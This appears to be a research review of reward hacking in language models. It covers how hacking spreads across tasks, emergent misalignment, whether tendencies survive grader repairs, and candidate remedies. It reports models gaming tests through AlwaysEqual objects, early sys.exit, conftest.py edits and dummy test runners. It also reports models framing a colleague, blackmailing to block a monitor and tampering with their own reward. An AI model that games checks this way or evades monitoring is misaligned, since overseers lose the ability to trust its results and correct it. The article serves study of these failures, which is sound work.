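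In the same study, a model's rate for one exploit was a poor guide to its rate for another, which is a reason to doubt that models have a single general willingness to hack. Across 21 games, Grok 4.1 Fast read hidden solutions in 56% of its runs but never edited an opponent's prompt. GLM-5.1 read hidden solutions in 10% of runs but read an opponent's private prompt in 60%. The exact figures aren't very reliable, because each model had only five runs per game and some exploits were easier to find than others.

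### How narrow training can cause broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a broader effect than the spread of hacking to new tasks. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour of many kinds. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

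Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that he thinks the training changes the character the model plays (Qureshi, 2026). An assistant that secretly sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very strange character, and pretraining text contains few like it. A generally malicious character is more familiar and explains the insecure code just as well. Evans acknowledges that this isn't a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

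In another experiment, his team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed his political views, which the team had left out of the training data. The data contained no bad behaviour to generalise from, so this result supports the idea that the model inferred a character.

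Betley's models, however, weren't reward hacking when they wrote insecure code, because they were imitating examples and no grader rewarded the flaws. A model that learns to skip tests because this scores well might also become broadly misaligned, or it might learn to treat the exploit as an ordinary way to finish a job.

### The UK AI Security Institute's reproduction

Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in its own training environments also behaved badly on unrelated evaluations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), who work at AISI, set out to reproduce this result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They couldn't tell from Anthropic's study whether the result would hold elsewhere, because they didn't have the models' parameters or full details of their training.

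The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two Olmo 3 models and two gpt-oss models on programming problems with three known loopholes, one of which lets a program exit before the tests run. In the "prompted" version, the instructions described the loopholes but told the model not to use them. In the other version, the instructions didn't mention the loopholes, but the researchers had first trained each model on about 70,000 invented documents about them, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. As a control, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

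In the prompted version, all four models learned to hack under most settings. After the document training, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither gpt-oss model did.

Misalignment was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues measured it by averaging results from six evaluations adapted from Anthropic's. Most of the increase in the document-trained models came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague. In the version that Jose and Stastny later used, the model is an assistant at a trading firm. It learns that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate a violation.

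| Document-trained run | Misaligned in Frame Colleague | Average of all six evaluations | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 5.7% | 3.8% |

The two Olmo 7B runs differed only in their random starting conditions, but their rates on Frame Colleague were 26 points apart. The first run had the highest average in the table, but its increase was not clearly significant because the control model with closed loopholes had also drifted towards misalignment. The increase for Olmo 32B was significant. In the prompted version, most of the increase came from Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption, a test in which a model can use blackmail to stop people from introducing a system that would monitor it. The larger gpt-oss model hardly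 changed.

An average that depends so heavily on one scenario is weak evidence of broad misalignment. In that scenario, framing a colleague would increase the AI's trading returns and influence, so a model that had learned to raise a score by any available means might do it without being generally hostile. Such behaviour would still be serious, but it would be closer to the reward hacking the model had learned.

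Training on the documents also significantly raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b before any reinforcement learning. According to Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic had found no such increase from documents alone. If researchers compared the final versions of these two models only with the originals, they would wrongly attribute this earlier increase to reward hacking. The control with closed loopholes avoids this mistake because it includes the document training too.

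Their judge counted only clear cases of malice, deception or the pursuit of power, after an earlier judge had wrongly scored gibberish and confusion as misalignment. Fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code, as Betley had done with other models, raised its average by only about 4 points. So the small increases after hacking may partly reflect how these models respond to any narrow bad training.

### A clearer positive result

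In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a more consistent effect in another open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would normally fail. The instructions hinted at the available hacks. In five separate runs, misalignment rose at about the time the model began to hack. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, and models trained with the loopholes closed scored much lower on misalignment.

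Their score combined Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption with eight measures from Petri, a system in which one AI model tests another in long conversations. The Petri measures cover behaviour such as deceiving users and helping people misuse the model, and the hacking models did worse on most parts of the combined score. This is stronger evidence of a broad effect than a rise in Frame Colleague alone would be. But the work covers only one model and one training environment. The scores also aren't comparable with AISI's, because several Petri measures count behaviour that is only disappointing or worth attention.

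Jose and Stastny also tested why the effect occurs. They suspect that pretraining links reward hacking with bad character, so that learning to reward hack also brings out bad character. To see whether such links affect which other traits a model picks up, they created a new link using about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. The model became much more likely to reason about ethics in that way only when these documents were combined with reinforcement learning.

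This is the best evidence in these studies for a mechanism by which reward hacking spreads. Learning to hack made the model act more like its idea of a reward hacker, including in ways that had never earned reward. The result also suggests that the side effects of an exploit may depend on what the model has read about people and machines that use it.

### Hacking without broader misalignment

Another 2026 experiment found almost no broader misalignment. Researchers trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments with many different exploits. They gave the models no hints or documents, so the models had to discover the exploits themselves. One exploit replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success.

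Both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned to reward hack frequently, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. They also hacked more in environments outside their training, including School of Reward Hacks tasks that didn't involve code. Yet their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment evaluations stayed close to zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, as it had before training.

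The researchers then tried to produce misalignment deliberately. Partway through training, they added instructions saying that hacking was completely unacceptable and a sign of a broken, misaligned model. They reasoned that a model that cheats while knowing it is wrong might come to see itself as bad. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, but the misalignment scores barely moved. The timing of the warnings weakens this evidence, because the models had already learned to hack by then. They learned to ignore the new text rather than to hack in defiance of it from the start.

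OpenAI's research on metagaming suggests something similar. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied an o3 training run that made the model think more about graders, and found no sign of a villainous character or of misaligned behaviour on two Anthropic evaluations. But successful hacking was rare in that run, so the result mainly shows that a model can become more concerned with graders without becoming generally malicious.

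### Why do the results differ?

The choice of model probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the negative experiment, reinforcement learning on exploits didn't make gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K2.5 broadly misaligned, but both became so when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour. Developers had already trained both models further after pretraining, which may have weakened any link between hacking and bad character.

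A second difference is how the models learned about the hacks. AISI and Jose and Stastny described them in instructions or documents, which may have led the models to represent "reward hacking" as one kind of misconduct committed by one kind of person. A model that discovers a trick while trying to pass a test might not form that association. This explanation would fit Jose and Stastny's results on learned associations. Training the same model in the same environments, with and without descriptions of the hacks, could test it, but the existing studies differ in too many other ways to provide that comparison.

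The variety of exploits might also matter. Learning a few tricks that work on every problem could encourage a model to see itself as "a reward hacker", whereas learning dozens of different exploits might teach it a set of techniques. The paper that reported the negative result suggests this explanation but acknowledges that it was proposed after the data were seen. Anthropic's environments were probably quite varied too, which counts against the explanation.

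When Golechha and colleagues penalised a model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, it more often hacked without mentioning the hack in its reasoning. They suspect that such hacks are closer to memorised routines and so spread less. They compared only a few runs, and the negative experiment used no such penalty, so the penalty can't explain its result.

The evaluations may also have missed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Evans describes a model trained on recipes that were mostly normal, except that those with fish or seafood contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question was about the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common safety measures can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. If a model learned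 to hack on code, the natural trigger would be a prompt that looks like its coding tasks, so general questions about its values could easily miss the misalignment.

Finally, published results may make the effect look more reliable than it is. In discussions of the negative result, researchers mentioned failed, unpublished attempts to cause emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack, though nobody knows how many there were.

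### A skill or a drive?

A model that hacks more on new tasks may have a transferable skill or a drive towards high scores, and the higher rate of hacking is compatible with both. A model with the skill knows more exploits and readily uses one that is easy to find, whereas a model with the drive should look for another exploit when the first one fails.

The negative experiment has the most useful evidence on this point. In coding environments like those in training, the models often tried one exploit after another until something worked. On the broad usage, that counts as a drive to pass the tests. In unfamiliar environments, they tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop. In one of these, a maze, the models could access the file that calculated the reward. They usually didn't look for it, though they exploited it the few times they found it. Outside familiar coding tasks,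 then, the models seem to have had the skill to reward hack but not much of a drive.

The training slightly penalised long outputs, which could also explain the lack of searching, because the models may have learned to give up early on anything. Researchers could check this by measuring how long the models persist with honest solutions in the same unfamiliar environments. If the models gave up on those just as quickly, the maze results would provide little evidence about whether they have a drive to hack.

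Countdown-Code and *Adversarial Reward Auditing* can't show whether a model has learned a drive or only a skill, because their transfer tests mostly record whether it cheats or gives in, not what it does after a failed attempt. In the HumanEval test, for example, researchers could give a model several attempts and change the visible tests each time, so that writing in the expected answers no longer worked. A model with only the skill would probably return to honest programming or fail, while a model with a drive would start looking for a way to change the test file.

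Emergent misalignment doesn't settle the question either. A model that praises a dictator in one answer and then helps someone with a spreadsheet has changed in character, but it isn't working towards any particular outcome. Fabricating evidence against a colleague to expand an AI programme is more like a drive, because it takes several steps and serves a clear end, but one scenario can't show whether the model would keep going if its first attempt failed.

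Suppose the company moves its support agent to sales, where a manager counts the calls it logs. If the agent logs calls that never happened, its cheating has spread to a new job. The manager then starts asking for recordings. If the agent goes back to phoning customers, its cheating was a skill that no longer works. If it starts faking recordings instead, it has a drive towards a high count.

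## Why can a tendency outlast the repair of the reward?

Correcting a grader doesn't change the model that trained under it. When the sales manager starts asking for recordings, the agent's parameters stay as they were until the company trains it again. Even then, retraining may change the agent only enough to earn reward on the corrected task. If part of the old habit lies in parameters the agent uses for all its work, as the spread of the goblin metaphors suggests it might, that part can remain.

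A model may also keep exploiting a repaired reward without a surviving tendency. The repair may have missed a flaw, or the model may still know how to exploit graders and start again once doing so earns reward. Experiments don't always distinguish these explanations from a surviving tendency.

### An illustration with ten flawed tasks

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an agent exploits the flaw in task $i$, and suppose that

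$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = s + a_i.$$

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 for a 50% chance, about −4 for 2% and about +4 for 98%. The term $s$ is the same for every task, so it represents a general tendency to exploit graders, while $a_i$ represents what the agent has learned about task $i$ alone. At the start, $s$ is −4 and every $a_i$ is 0, so the agent exploits any task 2% of the time.

Ten tasks have flawed graders, and training on them raises the log-odds on each from −4 to +4. The agent could get there by raising $s$ by 8, by raising each of the ten $a_i$ by 8, or by a mixture. Suppose training finds the mixture with the smallest total change, measured as a sum of squares. If $s$ rises by $x$, each $a_i$ has to rise by $8-x$, and the total is

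$$x^2 + 10(8-x)^2.$$

This is smallest when $x$ is 80/11, or about 7.27, and each $a_i$ then rises by only 0.73. Most of the change goes into $s$ because raising $s$ helps on all ten tasks at once.

The agent now gets an eleventh task it has never trained on, such as scheduling meetings. Its log-odds of exploiting this task are −4 + 7.27 = 3.27, so the probability has risen from 2% to 96%.

Suppose the company repairs one of the ten graders and trains the agent on all ten tasks again. On the repaired task, the log-odds have to come back down by 8. On the other nine they stay at +4, because exploiting still pays there. If $s$ falls by $y$, the repaired task's own number has to fall by $8-y$, and the other nine each have to rise by $y$ to make up for the loss. The total change is

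$$y^2 + 9y^2 + (8-y)^2,$$

which is smallest when $y$ is 8/11, or about 0.73. The shared number therefore drops only from 3.27 to 2.55, and the untrained task stays at 93%. An engineer who looks only at the repaired task would see exploitation fall from 98% to 2% and might think the problem was solved, but the agent has mostly learned an exception for that task.

Each further repair lowers $s$ by another 0.73:

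| Graders repaired, out of ten | Shared number $s$ | Chance of exploiting the untrained task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.27 | 96% |
| 1 | 2.55 | 93% |
| 5 | −0.36 | 41% |
| 9 | −3.27 | 4% |
| 10 | −4.00 | 2% |

In this illustration, the tendency outlasts a partial repair but not a complete one. The tasks that are still flawed keep $s$ high. If the company retrained the agent on the one repaired task without the other nine, $s$ would fall by 4 and the figure for the untrained task would drop to 33%.

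A complete repair can also fail if the agent can recognise the repaired tasks. Suppose all ten tasks now come with a notice that someone will check with the customer a week later. The agent can then learn another number, $c$, that applies only when the notice is present. The smallest change that lowers all ten log-odds by 8 comes mostly from $s$ and $c$, which fall by 3.81 each. That leaves $s$ at −0.54, so the agent still exploits the flaw 37% of the time on an untrained task without the notice.

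### What the illustration assumes

The assumption that training makes the smallest change has some mathematical support. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) proves it for simple linear models whose error has a finite minimum. In these models, when many parameter settings fit the data equally well, gradient descent, the standard training method, ends at the one closest to where it started. But language models are not linear, and the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes even linear networks as only a first step towards understanding deep ones.

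The survey also reports that in some simple networks, training can minimise either a sum of squares or a sum of absolute values, depending on how large the parameters are at the start. The result in the illustration would be worse with absolute values, because the whole rise of 8 would go into $s$. Repairing one task would then leave $s$ unchanged and the untrained task at 98%.

The illustration also assumes that $s$ matters equally on every task and is as easy to change as any $a_i$, but real tasks have more in common with some tasks than with others. The number of flawed tasks matters too. If only one task were flawed, $s$ and $a_1$ would each rise by 4, and the chance on an untrained task would be 50% rather than 96%.

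Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a candidate for $s$ in two small language models that could rewrite the tests for their own code. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday matters unrelated to programming, with one sentence in each pair describing an illegitimate shortcut. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sentences gave them a "shortcut" direction. During training, activity along this direction rose with the rate of hacking. It separated hacked from honest attempts almost perfectly, scoring 97 on a scale where 50 is guessing, while directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57.

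This suggests that the models represented a coding hack partly as a general shortcut. However, all the hacks involved rewriting the tests, so the result can't show that different exploits share a component. The steering experiments on School of Reward Hacks are better evidence of a shared component, since vectors from coding tasks also reduced hacking on tasks without code.

Another assumption is that training on a repaired task pushes the log-odds back to −4. This happens only if the agent can find an honest solution that earns more than a failed exploit. If the task is too hard, honest work and failed exploits both earn nothing, so training on the repaired task does little to change the agent's behaviour.

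Wu and Tang saw how much this matters even when the reward isn't repaired. In the first ten or so training steps, their models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own solutions failed the new checks. The models then went back to programming honestly for about 15 steps, but solved few of the medium and hard problems. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

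One of the two models kept solving easier problems honestly instead of returning to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models returned to hacking sooner. Honest work had only become the better option for a while, so an engineer who stopped watching at step 20 might have wrongly concluded that the models had given up hacking.

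A tendency can outlast the repair of the reward because a trained agent may be far from the best policy under the repaired reward, especially on tasks that the retraining left out. A theorem in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does not rule this out, because its guarantee covers only the best policy. The theorem concerns a process that repeatedly repairs a reward using people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. Under certain assumptions, once a further repair no longer changes which policy is best, that policy does at least as well as a chosen reference policy.

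### Switching the reward during training

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran the repair test directly in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* by changing the reward partway through training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems, showing it only the problem and not the tests. The proxy reward was the share of tests that the model's program passed in an incomplete set-up using pytest, a tool for testing Python code. The gold reward was the program's score in the complete set-up. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and less than 0.1 on the gold reward.

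The incomplete set-up left three kinds of exploit open:

- **AlwaysEqual:** the program returns an object that claims to be equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds.
- **sys.exit:** the program shuts itself down with a command that ends Python, before a test can fail.
- **conftest.py:** the program uses a settings file that pytest loads, which can change how the tests run.

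At first the model mostly solved problems honestly. Its average gold score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while its proxy score climbed to 0.86. Sustained hacking began at about step 164, when for the first time at least 25% of its solutions were hacks in two evaluations in a row. The hacking rate later approached 65%.

Beigi and colleagues also measured what the model understood about exploits. They showed each checkpoint the same set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether there was a concrete mechanism by which it could pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The "PRIME score" is the share of hacked solutions for which all three answers got at least 4.

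The PRIME score passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also predicted which checkpoints would soon hack more. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores reached a hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

Beigi and colleagues made several copies of the model at about step 180, when it was hacking 40% of the time and had a PRIME score of 0.74. They continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling the copies that anything had changed.

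In three of the copies, they blocked two kinds of exploit and left one open. Hacking shifted to the kind that still earned reward. After another 60 steps, the copy that could still use AlwaysEqual did so in 61% of its solutions. The copy left with conftest.py used it in 54%, and the copy left with sys.exit used it in 49%. In each copy, the open exploit made up 85–91% of all hacks. The model's ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did.

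An engineer who fixed two of the three flaws would therefore have gained very little. But the third exploit still earned full reward, so learning from reward could explain this result without a tendency that persists once the reward is gone.

Another copy trained on the gold reward, the most complete repair this experiment allows. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and the share of honest solutions that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49%. Its PRIME score hardly changed, ending at 0.71. After 80 steps of gold training, Beigi and colleagues brought back the original flawed reward. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

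### Knowledge of exploits or an inclination to use them?

Beigi and colleagues describe what survived as a capability, and their three questions support that description. Each has the model assess somebody's solution rather than say what it would do itself, so a security expert who had never cheated would score highly. After gold training, the model could still explain how AlwaysEqual fools a test, but being able to explain the trick doesn't mean the model would use it.

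The hacking rate is stronger evidence that the inclination had mostly gone, at least on these problems. The copy received the same kind of prompt before and after the switch, and the prompt didn't show which reward was in force, so the copy could not have been holding back because it saw a stricter grader. It hacked in only 3% of its solutions, which therefore reflects what it was inclined to do with a programming problem at the time. This result is close to the bottom row of the table for the ten tasks, where the company repairs everything and the agent returns to its starting point.

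The quick return could happen without a hidden inclination. Training can only reinforce hacks that the model tries, so a model that still hacks 3% of the time has a head start over one that almost never does. We can roughly estimate this head start with the simplified equation for the spread of reward-seeking, in which the time to climb from a rate $p_0$ to a rate $p$ is proportional to $1/p_0 - 1/p$. Going from 3% to 25% takes 33.3 − 4 = 29.3 units of time. The first climb took about 7.5 times as many steps, which would correspond to a starting rate of about 0.45%, or one hack in 220 attempts.

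If the original model hacked that rarely, the head start alone could explain the whole difference. If it hacked more often, something else must have sped up the return to hacking, and the exploits it had already learned are an obvious candidate. The calculation leaves out any change in the model's ability to solve problems honestly, which also affects how attractive a hack is.

Two other results show that having this knowledge is different from using it. In a separate test by Beigi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct ended its training with the highest PRIME score of the models compared, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. And when they removed the internal directions associated with PRIME while a model was running, its hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, while its accuracy on coding without a grader barely changed. So the model does use this knowledge when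 it hacks. But removing the directions also made it fail more problems outright and produce fewer partly correct solutions, so they seem to affect how it handles tests more generally, not just whether it hacks.

In one branch of the experiment, the reward was a random number, and the PRIME score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 within 70 steps. This is hard to explain under any interpretation, because knowledge that survives 80 steps of sound training should also survive 70 steps of random rewards. The random rewards may have damaged the model's abilities in general, in which case it would also have become worse at explaining ordinary bugs. Testing whether it did would show whether the random rewards had removed anything specific to exploits.

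To find out whether an inclination survived, researchers could compare the gold-trained copy, which had a history of hacking, with a model trained on the gold reward from the start. They would give both models unfamiliar tasks with flawed graders, such as filling in expense claims, and record what they did before any further training. If the copy exploited more of these tasks, some of its inclination would have outlasted the repair. If the two behaved alike at first but the copy learned to hack faster, it would have kept only the knowledge of how to hack.

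An older experiment comes closer to this comparison. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious exploits, starting with flattery. In a small proportion of cases, the models then rewrote their own reward, which they had not been trained to do. Retraining them not to game the early tasks made this tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

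The illustration would predict a partial reduction like this, because lowering $s$ on the early tasks should also lower the chance of a later exploit that the retraining never covered. But the tampering was rare to begin with, so it is hard to say how much of the tendency remained.

### Does misalignment elsewhere also remain?

Beigi and colleagues tested their checkpoints on the questions that Betley's team had used to detect emergent misalignment, which involve no code or grader. Checkpoints with higher PRIME scores gave more misaligned answers. A linear fit accounts for 77% of the variation in misalignment between checkpoints ($R^2 = 0.77$).

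But almost any two quantities that grow during training will be strongly correlated across its checkpoints, so the length of the model's answers might predict misalignment too. Beigi and colleagues respond that the PRIME score rose about 45 steps before misalignment did. This timing is a reason to use the score as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. The researchers acknowledge that they have not given a complete causal account.

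The copy trained on the gold reward offers a way to separate the possibilities, because it has a high PRIME score and a low hacking rate. If it still gave misaligned answers, broad misalignment would have outlasted both the flawed reward and the hacking. If its answers improved as its hacking declined, misalignment would be tied to the model's behaviour rather than its knowledge.

A repair might appear to have removed a tendency, or to have failed to, because of some superficial feature of the retraining data. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

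### Patching one exploit at a time

Engineers often deal with exploits one by one, as they find them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what happens when this goes on for a long time. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. A language model reads the rules and the scoring system and proposes a strategy in plain language. A second model simulates and scores the outcome. One environment rewards a traveller for reaching a destination as cheaply as possible. The trained model suggested buying a "hidden city" ticket, a cheaper flight to somewhere further away, and getting off at the stopover.

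After every successful exploit, the system wrote a new rule, called a patch, meant to close the loophole, and added it to the model's instructions. Strategies that broke a patch earned nothing. In five environments, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores mostly came early, so the patches, or the shrinking supply of easy loopholes, limited what the model could gain. But the model kept finding new loopholes, 65 in the airline environment and 64 in one about drug patents.

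Many of the later strategies were earlier ones reworded. Liu and colleagues explain that the patches often blocked the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, the model changed its wording to get around the patches and kept the underlying scheme. Similarly, if a patch forbids the support agent from closing a ticket after a single reply, the agent could send two empty replies and then close it.

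Nobody had repaired the reward, so this need not be a tendency that resists every repair. The scoring system still gave points for the same outcomes, and a patch only closed one way of reaching them. Another experiment in the study suggests that the unrepaired reward was enough to keep producing exploits. After every three steps, in three environments, the researchers reset the parameters that reinforcement learning had changed, which deleted any tendency the model had acquired. The model still rediscovered 67% of the known loopholes on average, compared with 70% without the resets.

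After training on the environments based on real regulations, the model found more loopholes in the invented environments than models trained directly on the invented ones, by more than 15 percentage points in the best case. What it learned could be a general skill at finding gaps in rules. It is harder to say whether it is also a tendency, because every environment rewarded the model for high scores and none tested what it would do without that reward.

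New exploits can appear even after engineers repair the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply to patients in counselling conversations. The reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, but it also favoured certain mannerisms. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% during training. Scores on a separate benchmark of counselling quality improved and then declined, while the reward kept rising.

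The researchers collected the mannerisms that training had exploited and built about 15,000 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply avoided them. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original examples, retrained the reward model and used it to train the counsellor. Quality again rose and then fell while the reward went up, and the counsellor exploited mostly different mannerisms.

A surviving tendency is unlikely to explain this result, although it resembles the rerouting in Beigi's experiment. Correcting a reward model in this way means restarting the counsellor's training, so the new counsellor had no tendencies left over from the old reward. The retrained reward model had other flaws. It agreed with the psychologists' preferences on 78.6% of the test pairs, hardly more than the original's 78.5%, which left plenty of room for such flaws.

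A useful check is to train a fresh model on the repaired reward alongside the old one. If both exploit the reward equally, it is still flawed, and the old model's history may be irrelevant. If only the old model exploits it, something in that model's parameters has survived from its earlier training.

### When there is nothing left to exploit

Reward hacking can also fall sharply after changes that don't alter the model. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models practical tasks, such as analysing logs and building data pipelines, that could be done honestly or through shortcuts in the environment. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log. It found a file listing the answers in a folder meant for the grader and copied them.

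Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit. He removed access to files that the models didn't need, protected the files that the grader relied on, checked each step separately and randomised intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before. Once o3 could no longer access the answer file, it solved the log task honestly.

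For anyone who runs such an agent, this is a large improvement with few drawbacks. But the models had the same parameters in both conditions, and so the same tendencies. The whole difference of 5.7 percentage points must come from the environment. Suppose, to take invented figures, that agents find a usable shortcut in 10% of their runs and take it 65% of the time, so that they exploit 6.5% of runs. If hardening reduces the share of runs with a usable shortcut to about 1.2%, the exploit rate falls to 0.8%, even though the agents still take 65% of the shortcuts they find.

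Another of Thaman's results shows how a low exploit rate can hide a tendency. He made the tasks harder, with more data, tighter limits and more distractions, but left the shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution now took 23 tool-using steps, up from 12. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% in o3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had not exploited any of the standard tasks, but they exploited 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones.

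The increases for these two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually, since each model attempted only a few dozen tasks in each condition. The pattern across all 13 models is much stronger evidence. A model's exploit rate depends on how hard the task is to solve honestly, which shortcuts exist, and what the model is inclined to do, so neither a rate of 0% on easy tasks nor one of 0.8% in a hardened environment measures that inclination.

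Hardening an environment could still weaken a tendency if developers then trained the model in it, because the model's exploits would no longer earn reward. In the illustration, they would repair some or all of the ten tasks and train the model on them again. To find out whether this had worked, they would have to test the retrained model in a setting that the retraining had left out, where the old shortcuts were still available, and see whether it used them.

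## Which remedy fits which failure?

After diagnosing a failure, engineers can change the reward or environment, the range of training situations, or the model's general disposition. The right choice depends on what keeps the failure going. An exploit continues because it earns reward, so engineers need to stop rewarding it. A misgeneralised goal continues because training never included a situation where pursuing it reduced the reward. The reward is already right, but training needs to include situations where the misgeneralised goal and the intended goal lead to different actions. A drive can continue where no grader applies, so correcting any particular grader may leave most of it intact.

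| Diagnosis | Remedy | How to check that it worked | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Repair the reward or the environment | Train a fresh copy on the repaired reward and measure the intended outcome separately | The reward rises while quality falls, or a new exploit replaces the old one |
| Misgeneralised goal | Add training situations where the two goals come apart | Test on a kind of situation that neither the old nor the added training included | The model handles the added cases as exceptions and fails on the next new kind |
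| Drive | Change the disposition itself | Repeat the breadth and obstacle tests in untrained settings, including some that resemble the original training | Standard tests look clean, but the behaviour returns with a familiar cue or a new reward for it |

### Repairs and wider training in practice

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that had learned to rewrite the checks on its number puzzles. One remedy penalised hacking. An honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failure 0, and a hack $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

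A hack therefore still received more reward than a failure. If the model can solve a puzzle honestly with probability $q$, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a hack that is certain to work only when $q > 1-p$. That threshold is 25% at the largest penalty and 75% at the smallest. Larger penalties did work better in the experiment, but even the smallest kept hacking below 20%, and the number of honest solutions continued to grow.

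The improvement carried over to other programming tasks. As the penalty increased, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. But the penalty applied throughout reinforcement learning, so it may have stopped the habit from growing rather than removed an established one.

Khalifa and colleagues got an even better result by removing the few cheating examples from the data for the first round of fine-tuning. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy. This method requires someone to check the data once for correct answers, whereas the penalty requires a detector that runs throughout training.

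The CoinRun result is encouraging for misgeneralised goals, since placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels made the failure much rarer. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a language model. Gemma 2B was trained on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user always proposed the right answer. Both "agree with the user" and "agree if the answer is right" fitted every example, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. The obvious remedy is to add examples where the user is wrong and the model corrects them, and Wichers and colleagues trained a comparison model this way.

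The support company could do the same for its quick-ticket agent by adding 200 tickets about rows missing from exports. It should then test the agent on another problem that takes a long time to fix, such as duplicate invoices. If the agent closes those tickets early, it may have learned only to keep tickets about exports open.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the agent has a drive to close things, but the company treats the early closures as an exploit and fixes only the counter. The agent may then behave well in the inbox but still confirm meetings too early, as in the repair test. A manager who looked only at the inbox might trust it to approve invoices, where closing an item early sends money to the wrong people.

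The opposite mistake is to treat a narrow exploit as a drive. Suppose the company trains the agent on general lessons about patience but leaves the counter unchanged. Each closure still earns a point, so the next round of ordinary training can bring the exploit back. The lessons may also make the agent hesitate over simple requests. If 900 of the week's 1,000 tickets are password resets and the agent hesitates over 5% of the resets, 45 customers wait unnecessarily.

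Confusing an exploit with a misgeneralised goal also leads to the wrong remedy. The quick-ticket agent's grader is sound, so rewriting it wastes effort and may introduce a flaw. Giving the closure-count agent more varied tickets doesn't help, because it is rewarded for closing those early as well.

When the diagnosis is uncertain, it makes sense to fix known flaws in the reward first. If the grader still rewards the bad behaviour, later training works against whatever the developer has taught the model about its general conduct.

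### Forbidding the behaviour

The easiest way to counter a disposition is to tell the model not to act on it. Roth and colleagues tried this in three puzzle games with planted exploits. Some prompts gave only the rules of the game, others told the model to follow them, and the strictest explicitly prohibited hacking. Models still hacked in some runs under the strictest prompts.

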